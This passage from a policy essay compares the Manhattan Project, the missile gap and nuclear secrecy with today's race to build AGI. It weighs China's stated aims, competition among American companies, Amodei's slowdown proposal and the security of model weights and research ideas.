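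Holloway's estimate of about 1951 assumes that the Soviet Union got no help from spying, but that the Manhattan Project still took place. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 because of Hiroshima, and his scientists then worked knowing that a bomb was possible. The British programme drew on people who had worked at Los Alamos. Without the American project, a government would have had to spend billions in peacetime on enormous plants for a weapon that might not work. The early 1950s therefore look like an optimistic date, and the bomb could have come a decade or more later, though nobody can date it more exactly.

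Even the shortest plausible delay would have mattered a great deal. A bomb first tested in 1951 could not have destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. It would have arrived in peacetime or during a different war, and perhaps in a country other than the United States. Chadwick was probably right in 1941 that some country would eventually build a bomb, but the bomb was inevitable only in that sense. One government's decision determined when it happened, who had it first and where they used it.

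### Falling costs and the number of builders

The price of training an AI model of a given ability falls every year, so more and more people could build one, while an atomic bomb still costs too much for a private company. This difference is probably the best argument that a ban on AGI would be harder to maintain than the limits on nuclear weapons.

Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. Much of the decline comes from algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that get the same result with less computing. Aschenbrenner put the gain at about 3.2 times a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it had reached about four times, possibly including better hardware. Later that year Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. When they tested the main innovations on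 small models and added other published results, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

The range matters. Suppose a certain model costs $1 billion to train today, which only a few companies and states could afford, while thousands of organisations could afford $10 million.

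| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the same training costs $10 million |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 2.5 times | 5 years |
| 4 times | 3 years |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times, at least in the first two rows. But the figures cover only the final training of a model whose recipe is already known, and leave out the experiments needed to find that recipe.

Dafoe thinks the price of computing confines breakthroughs in AI to a fairly narrow window of time. Some of the basic ideas behind neural networks, the technique today's AI depends on, existed long before computers were cheap enough for them to work well. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody will probably find what others missed. Maas gives choice a larger role in the same history, because early funding and attention went to a rival approach based on explicit symbols and may have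 delayed neural networks by decades. Both could be right, since the price of computing may have set the earliest date neural networks could succeed, while funding decisions determined how much later they did.

This suggests that restraint on AGI would be easiest now and would get harder. The most advanced models currently need so much money and so many chips that a handful of companies and two governments could stop the work. In five or ten years, they might also have to stop universities, smaller countries and criminals from repeating whatever the leaders had already done. A temporary delay would still be worthwhile if people used it to make the technology safer.

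But the falling price is partly a result of the race. AI companies pay for much of the research that makes training more efficient, and their orders pay for better chips. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some of the largest gains show up only when developers train very large models. If governments stopped the largest training runs, fewer people would discover such gains, and the price would probably fall more slowly than in the table, though nobody knows by how much. Extending the curve past a ban means assuming that the ban would have no effect on research.

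Maas himself expects AI to be harder to restrain than most of the technologies on his list. The abandoned ones often needed many years of work before they produced any return, belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, or repelled the public. AI earns money at every stage and has many owners. Public hostility could still grow, but it has not stopped any developer so far.

### What would count as evidence

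Building AGI would prove the claim that it will arrive "eventually", but almost nothing short of a proof that AGI is impossible could refute it. Such a proof is unlikely because human brains show that matter can produce general intelligence, although they don't show that people can engineer it. The claim is probably true, but it is of very little help to anyone deciding what to build now, because it is compatible with a wait of five years or five hundred.

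"Soon" is easier to test if people first agree on a definition and a deadline. They had not done so when Brockman announced the era of AGI. A useful forecast would name particular kinds of work, the level of human performance to match, and the year.

To test whether AGI has to take a particular form, one could compare developers who work under different constraints and cannot easily copy one another, as was once true of Soviet and American mathematicians. If developers with few chips also ended up relying on very large general models, that form would look hard to avoid. If they got comparable results from a collection of specialised tools, large general models would look like a choice that rich companies had made.

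The replaceability argument depends on the claim that AGI will arrive whatever one developer does, and researchers could already study that claim. They could measure how long competitors take to match a result that a leading company has kept secret. A gap of a few months rather than several years would suggest that the leader is replaceable. A short gap is much weaker evidence when the leader has published its methods or released its model, since competitors may have been quick only because the leader went first. The same doubt applies to Zuckerberg's remark that companies copy most innovations within months. The most direct test would be for a leading company to stop for a year while outsiders watched whether the others sped up, slowed down or carried on at the same pace.

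## Whether rivals are really racing

A government that hurries because of a rival needs to judge correctly what the rival is doing. The United States raced Germany to build an atomic bomb in the early 1940s and the Soviet Union to build missiles in the late 1950s. Both times, the rival was doing far less than American officials feared.

### The German bomb

In 1939 the fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable. German scientists had just discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany. Einstein warned Roosevelt in a letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

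The German army started a uranium project, but in June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Heisenberg and other physicists and concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons, and Heisenberg could not promise Speer that a chain reaction wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Germany gave up on a bomb and kept a small research effort aimed at a reactor, in the same year that the American army took over the American bomb programme.

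The Allies did not know how far Germany had got toward a bomb. Late in 1943 General Groves set up a team of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out. In Strasbourg in November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by one of Heisenberg's colleagues and concluded that Germany did not even have a working reactor. Alsos confirmed this in April 1945, when it reached the last German reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

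Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. When a British colleague told him in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, he resigned. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and he agreed not to tell the others why he was going.

Rotblat later said that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the time Germany was no longer a rival, the project had enough money, staff and new purposes to continue.

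The case for starting the bomb project is much stronger than the case for continuing it after the German threat had gone. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and even a small chance that Hitler alone would have one could justify an expensive project. By the end of 1944 that justification had gone. The Allies could also have tried harder before then to find out whether Germany was building a bomb, since Groves set up the Alsos intelligence mission more than a year after Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb program.

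Someone who wants to race China to AGI can make the same insurance argument. But the scientists at Los Alamos thought the chance of destroying the world with their test was negligible, while many people who expect superintelligence think that building it could be a disaster. If they are right, racing against a rival who may not exist risks causing that disaster as well as wasting money.

### The missile gap

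In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, more than a year before the United States did. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The following month the Gaither Report, by a committee advising President Eisenhower, warned of a coming Soviet advantage in missiles. This "missile gap" would have been very dangerous, because a large Soviet force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

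Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on the problem at RAND, a research organisation. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, with thousands to follow. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

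In 1961 better intelligence showed how wrong the forecasts had been. Ellsberg puts the true number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The declassified intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States was ahead on either figure, but it still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

The Soviet effort was real. Soviet engineers had tested a missile first, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning missiles out "like sausages". The mistake was to infer from one successful test and some boasting that the Soviet Union was building as many missiles as it could. It built hundreds later in the 1960s, after the United States had done so.

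The two false alarms show that a rival's ability to build something is poor evidence that it has decided to build it, so the claim that China is racing to AGI needs evidence that China has decided to race. They do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. After the war, American officials commonly expected the Soviet Union to need much longer than the four years it took to test an atomic bomb.

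### What China has said and done

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan's goal was to lead an industry, and later plans have mostly been about using AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its priorities are spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population.

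China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies that governments want to spread rather than keep to themselves, as they try to do with an atomic bomb.

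The most useful evidence is about computing power. A government trying to reach AGI before the United States would probably gather its scarce chips in one place, but Transformer finds no concerted effort to do that.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made a version of the inevitability argument when he said that AGI was certain to arrive, and he called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

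Transformer plays down these ambitions by comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Alibaba would have been a harder case for its argument, but even Alibaba's three-year total is less than half of what Meta expects to invest in 2026.

Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI will need a body to interact with the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, makes the more practical argument that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. China's strong factories and plentiful industrial data suit a strategy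 of applying AI widely.

If a shortage of chips is what keeps Chinese companies from sprinting, they might start once they have more. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the US government does not consistently act as if it were racing either.

### The size of the gap

Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the best open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the institute was not comparing countries.

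A seven-month gap shows that China has very capable developers, but it doesn't show much about their goals. A company that wants to sell cheap, useful software and one that wants to reach superintelligence first could both be seven months behind. Copying makes the gap even harder to interpret. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that in September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models through a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

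Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead. If the lead is seven months and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs, China catches up after 14 months. The Americans make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain seven extra months for safety, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

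That calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, slower American progress would leave them less to copy and slow them down too. Some people cite Chinese copying as evidence of a fierce race, but it is also a reason to think the United States could safely slow down for longer.

A lead in models is also only one kind of lead. Bauschard lists others, including robotics, manufacturing, energy and the ability to work AI into institutions, and points out that one country need not hold them all. By the estimates he cites, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. But China could still have more AI at work in factories and vehicles. A military threat depends on a particular ability that the other side cannot match, such as launching a cyberattack it cannot detect.

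### The critique of race rhetoric and the reply to it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made the best-known case against the idea that the US and China are racing. His paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the simplest form of the objection: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

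In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a large investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

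The best reply is that a Chinese Manhattan Project might leave no sign in public documents. The American one did not appear in any published plan in 1942. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the way American politicians use the race but acknowledges that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque and that scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes.

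How much this reply weakens the case depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that China has a secret AGI project. She thinks the official plans would not mention AGI 80 per cent of the time if the project existed and 95 per cent of the time if it didn't. The omission should then lower her suspicion only to about 17 per cent. Chips are harder to hide. If she thinks a secret project's chips would escape notice only 30 per cent of the time, then finding no unusual concentration of chips should lower her suspicion from 20 per cent to about 7. A critic of the race story should therefore rely more on chips, spending and the movements of researchers than on the wording of plans.

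A defender of racing can also say that China's present aims matter less than what it could do next. A government that is seven months behind and has several companies pursuing AGI could change its mind quickly, especially after a demonstration as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, contains a hint of this. The Korea Times quotes his warning that AI in hostile hands could threaten "our political, institutional, and ideological security". He cited the ability of American systems, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, to find weaknesses in computer networks at scale.

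This is a good reason to watch China closely and keep the means of responding, but a weaker reason to sprint now, because an American sprint is one of the things most likely to change China's mind.

### The race between American companies

Under a strict test for a race, such as requiring official plans that name AGI as the goal and a government that pools computing power, the United States would not be racing either. The Genesis Mission does not mention AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, the race is a competition for customers, which a country can win by selling chips to its rivals.

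The evidence of a race between companies is much stronger, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

| | Signs of a race to AGI | Signs against |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Five-Year Plan mentions paths to general AI; growing alarm about American systems | AI+ omits AGI; no known pooling of chips |
| American government | Trump's "whoever wins AI wins"; calls for a national project | Advisers who doubt that AGI is near; chip sales to China |
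| Chinese companies | Several name AGI as their aim | Much less money and fewer advanced chips; some scientists prefer other routes |
| American companies | AGI is the stated aim; hundreds of billions of dollars in investment; safety promises that depend on competitors | Several leaders endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 |

Competition among American companies also clearly fits the definition of a race, and confirming it doesn't require an intelligence service. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, and Zuckerberg thinks a two-month lead is very valuable.

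Which solution would work depends on who is racing. A treaty with China would not stop OpenAI and Google from hurrying because of each other, but American law could slow both without Beijing's agreement. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify what is really a race against one another.

In an early example reported by The New Yorker and recounted by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman had already used the analogy to describe his plan for his own company. If the official was right, Altman then applied it to China to help win government funding.

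Others have invoked the race for smaller purposes. Opponents funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned voters that a 2024 California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute found industry and national security figures citing the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang later criticised the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

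Transformer is not neutral. The writer of its article co-wrote a study on the same subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work are not independent evidence. Transformer also discloses its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, which supported some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's view of the race. Still, the advertisements and lobbying documents the article cites are public, so anyone can check them.

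### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, published before any of those lobbying campaigns, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running one. Even if nobody is racing, the talk can make people see safety rules as a handicap and foreign researchers as enemies. If a race starts, developers have a reason to cut corners and governments have more reason to fight. Victory brings a third set of dangers, because the winner holds the power that everyone was racing for. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitious national goals and companies' competition for the few talented researchers.

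In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, talk of winning is most likely to start a race when governments see only a modest benefit in mutual restraint. Each country holds back only if it is sure enough that the other will too. The threshold was 11 per cent with the payoffs Katzke and Futerman used, and 50 per cent when mutual restraint was worth less. Suppose each government is 60 per cent sure of the other, and a year of speeches about winning reduces this to 45 per cent. Both would still hold back with the lower threshold, but with the higher one both would start racing, and each would soon have proof that it was right to worry.

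There is little direct evidence about the effects of race talk, and most studies describe the talk itself. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, review how writers justify the comparison with the Cold War and the many ways to challenge it. *Is There an AI Cold War?* finds that the AI Cold War story spread in the months before the European Union announced new laws for digital companies in December 2020. This timing fits the suspicion that people use the story to oppose regulation, but does not prove it. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission to the government on its 2025 AI Action Plan, including in every policy proposal, but these counts do not show whether the lobbying influenced anyone.

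Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published the next year as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with either a warning from Elon Musk or an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, and working hard to cooperate with China.

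The call to stay ahead made little difference. Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed opinions, by reducing support for military investment. This suggests that ordinary people are not easily persuaded to support a race and that warnings can change their minds. But because even the control group heard that a race was beginning, the experiment could not measure the effect of that claim. Officials' beliefs also matter more than the public's.

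Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but if the effect is common, American talk of a race weakens the people who might persuade China to hold back.

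In June 2026 a group of British experts criticised the idea of an AI arms race in a collection of essays, which the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces. Their main complaint was that the idea is self-fulfilling. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think its power comes more from this than from its accuracy.

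### The answers to Amodei

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing AI down and warned that it would be very dangerous for China to get ahead. But The Korea Times also quotes him as writing that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to allow no sales of powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

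Trump replied the next day in Ireland, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. He later called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His vice president, JD Vance, was calmer, saying that Americans should not fear AI but that its risks needed thought (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

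David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that Sacks suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks was rejecting the replaceability argument, but he did not explain what would happen if one company slowed and the others did not.

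The response in Beijing focused on what the essay said about China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

These reactions support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about cooperation. Amodei had agreed with Trump that China must not lead. Trump used that premise to reject the slowdown, and Chinese officials used it to dismiss the proposal as containment. But the reactions don't show that talk made China race. Guo called for countries to work together, and the two governments agreed to start talks on AI later that month. China also had a material complaint, since limits on chips would hurt its companies however Amodei described them.

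If the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it advanced computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The chip controls protect the lead that Amodei wants to use for a slowdown, but they also make it harder to get China to agree to a longer one.

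## What secrecy achieves

American officials misjudged the German bomb programme partly because they had little information about it, and they worked hard to keep their own programme secret from Germany. People who want the United States to keep its lead in AI now call for similar protection. The long history of nuclear secrecy, which began with a few physicists acting on their own, shows what secrecy can do.

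### Szilard's ban on publication

Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In January 1939 he learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If the split released more neutrons, those could split further atoms, perhaps causing an explosion. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, who was studying fission at Columbia University in New York, at first dismissed the idea.

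Fermi reluctantly went along, and by the end of March Szilard's group had a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. He cabled on 7 April that his opinion was "to publish now".

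His team thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They believed in open science, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also made a form of the replaceability argument, expecting that others would publish if they held back. They assumed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiments. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it had already delayed its papers.

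On 22 April the French team published its estimate that each split released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. A senior colleague at Columbia persuaded Fermi to keep the result secret. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Aschenbrenner retells this story in *Situational Awareness* as a lesson for AI laboratories. But the British, who were on the same side, also dismissed carbon because they did not have Fermi's result. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average,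 but may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to let a committee check papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks the physicists had censored the whole field in the United States without government help. But the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred from the lack of papers that a bomb programme was under way, as Alex Wellerstein notes in a discussion on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

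### Groves, Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

General Groves replaced voluntary secrecy with compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the army isolated Los Alamos because it thought universities could not keep secrets. Even there, Oppenheimer had to compromise in 1943 between Groves's rule and the free discussion scientists wanted. Szilard, who by then opposed the restrictions, argued that they slowed the work.

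Part of the case for compartments is that a secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. With 15 people, the chance that at least one of them will is 14 per cent. With 150, it is 78 per cent. The figure of 150 is close to a real estimate from November 1950, when the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Gordon Dean, said that only about that many people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the time, quotes him as saying that Klaus Fuchs "knew all about it".

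Fuchs was a German-born physicist and a Communist who arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that they caught no spies at Los Alamos. The known spies there included Fuchs and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. Together the spies gave Moscow a reasonably complete account of implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb. Compartmentalization could not stop Fuchs, because he needed the information he passed on to do his job.

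Soviet secrecy made the stolen information harder to use. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues about the spies. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which summarises Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, he passed on stolen ideas by suggesting them at meetings as promising lines of research. His physicists then repeated the work themselves. They also had to make their own plutonium, because the spies could not supply it.

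Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly close. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts a much earlier conversation in which Flerov put it at one or two years at most, and Dean said much the same in 1950. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Wellerstein is inclined to think the Soviet Union would have had a bomb at about the same time anyway, because the main obstacles were industrial.

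Even perfect secrecy would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb by at most about two years. That delay was still worth something to Groves. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals wanted to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, and did not expect to keep it from them for ever. Amodei hopes to gain a similar amount of time, about a year or two, by pacing AI.

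The discovery of the leak also affected the arms race. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession in January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear whether the confession influenced that order, but the Fuchs case certainly influenced the next one.

### What the government published and what it locked up

Groves also commissioned a book about the project, the Smyth Report, which the government published within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki. In it, the physicist Henry Smyth described the laboratories, the factories and the basic science. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives the rules for what the report could include. Every item had to be useful to readers, and scientists had to know it already or be able to guess it. It also had to be either irrelevant to making bombs or easy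 to rediscover. "Easy" meant that 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could find it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

This was a sensible test, because hiding something that a rival can soon work out gains little. Publishing the report also helped Groves protect the remaining secrets. It showed journalists and former employees how much they could discuss, and Secrecy News (2021) quotes Wellerstein's remark that disclosure "could be a form of control". But under the rules, the report included most of the physics without most of the engineering. Many readers concluded that the bomb depended on a secret formula, when the hardest part for another country was building the factories.

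The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy the rule in peacetime. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exceptions were data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Information on these subjects was therefore secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government last classified privately produced information in this way in 2001.

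Groves's scientific advisers had doubts about long-term secrecy. In November 1945 a committee that included Oppenheimer told him there were probably good reasons to keep much of the science secret if a war was likely within five or ten years. But the committee thought the same policy would weaken the United States "disastrously" over about twenty years, because open science would make the country stronger.

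### Whom the secrecy kept out

Critics often claim that nuclear secrecy kept Congress and the public out more effectively than it kept out the Soviet Union. Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), gives them a good deal of support. Reviewing the book in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), Jonathan Hunt notes that Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at stopping leaks to the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies.

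Keeping the Manhattan Project from Congress was partly deliberate. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, advised Roosevelt to ask Congress for the money without defending the project before a committee, which he wrote would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* adds that Bush feared no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. He and Roosevelt eventually told a few members of Congress about the project, but not Harry Truman, then a senator, who spent years trying to audit it. Soviet leaders, however, were well informed about the project by 1945.

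Without qualification, though, the claim goes too far. Truman learned enough about the project's purpose to let it slip to a constituent. Newspapers printed leaks, and many politicians and journalists in Washington knew the army was working on some kind of atomic weapon. The claim also leaves out Germany, the enemy from which Groves originally tried to keep the project secret. German physicists in British custody in August 1945 seemed surprised by the news of Hiroshima, and some suspected it was propaganda.

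But a legislature cannot oversee a project it knows about only through rumour. Soviet physicists could use fragments of the secret, but members of Congress who had heard a rumour needed official confirmation before they could act on it in public, so they could not debate whether to continue once Germany was out of the race. The claim is therefore right about oversight, even though plenty of people in Washington had some idea of what was going on.

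After years of research, Wellerstein wrote that he still did not know whether nuclear secrecy works. It had different purposes at different times, from keeping German scientists off the subject to surprising Japan, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

### OpenAI becomes less open

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised something close to the opposite of Groves's system. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. This fitted Altman's plan for a nonprofit that would hold the technology on everyone's behalf.

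The founders were already less committed to openness in private. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In his view, the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published, but also to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

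In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason counted, because a company worried only about competition would hide the same things. OpenAI did publish a separate account of GPT-4's dangers and how it had tried to reduce them.

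### How weights and ideas leak

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises think that companies still reveal far too much, mostly by accident. They want security strong enough to resist a foreign intelligence service. Both reports focus on two things a spy could take: the weights of a trained model and the ideas behind it.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. If a company let only 10 kilobytes a second leave the computers that hold them, copying all the weights would take more than three years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. At the same rate, a page of notes on how to train the model could be copied in less than a second.

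A company can therefore protect weights much as a bank protects cash. It knows what it has to protect and where, so it can keep fewer copies, limit the connections, and require several people to approve access. This is difficult to do well, because the company has to run its models in many data centres to serve customers, and an insider might walk out with a disk.

Research ideas are harder to contain. Researchers take them to their next jobs, and California, where many of the companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. The main protections are the ones Groves used, such as background checks and telling fewer people. Aschenbrenner recommends such measures. They slow down research, as they did at Los Alamos, because people solve problems faster when they can talk to one another.

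Stolen weights and stolen methods benefit a thief differently. Someone who steals weights can use the model straight away without paying to train it, if they have enough chips to run it, but the model soon loses value as newer ones appear. Using a stolen method takes skill and many more chips, but it can improve every later model. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered the theft of methods the more urgent problem. He expected the theft of weights to become the greater danger once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then use the stolen model to do that research.

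Neither kind of security hides what a company reveals by selling its product. Quist describes the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, because it showed everyone that a bomb would work. Similarly, when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth pursuing, even though it hid the details of its method and most of the model's reasoning. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which may already have been working on the idea, had released a model with comparable abilities and published its own method.

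If the American lead in AI is about seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, keeping a method secret for four months protects more than half of it. The Smyth Report allowed the publication of anything a small team could rediscover within a year, and by that standard a four-month secret is nearly useless. But the government wrote that rule when it expected to stay ahead for years. Secrecy about methods is therefore most valuable to someone who expects a short race, and the advice Groves's committee gave in 1945 suggests that it becomes a burden if the race is long.

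### What closed development hides

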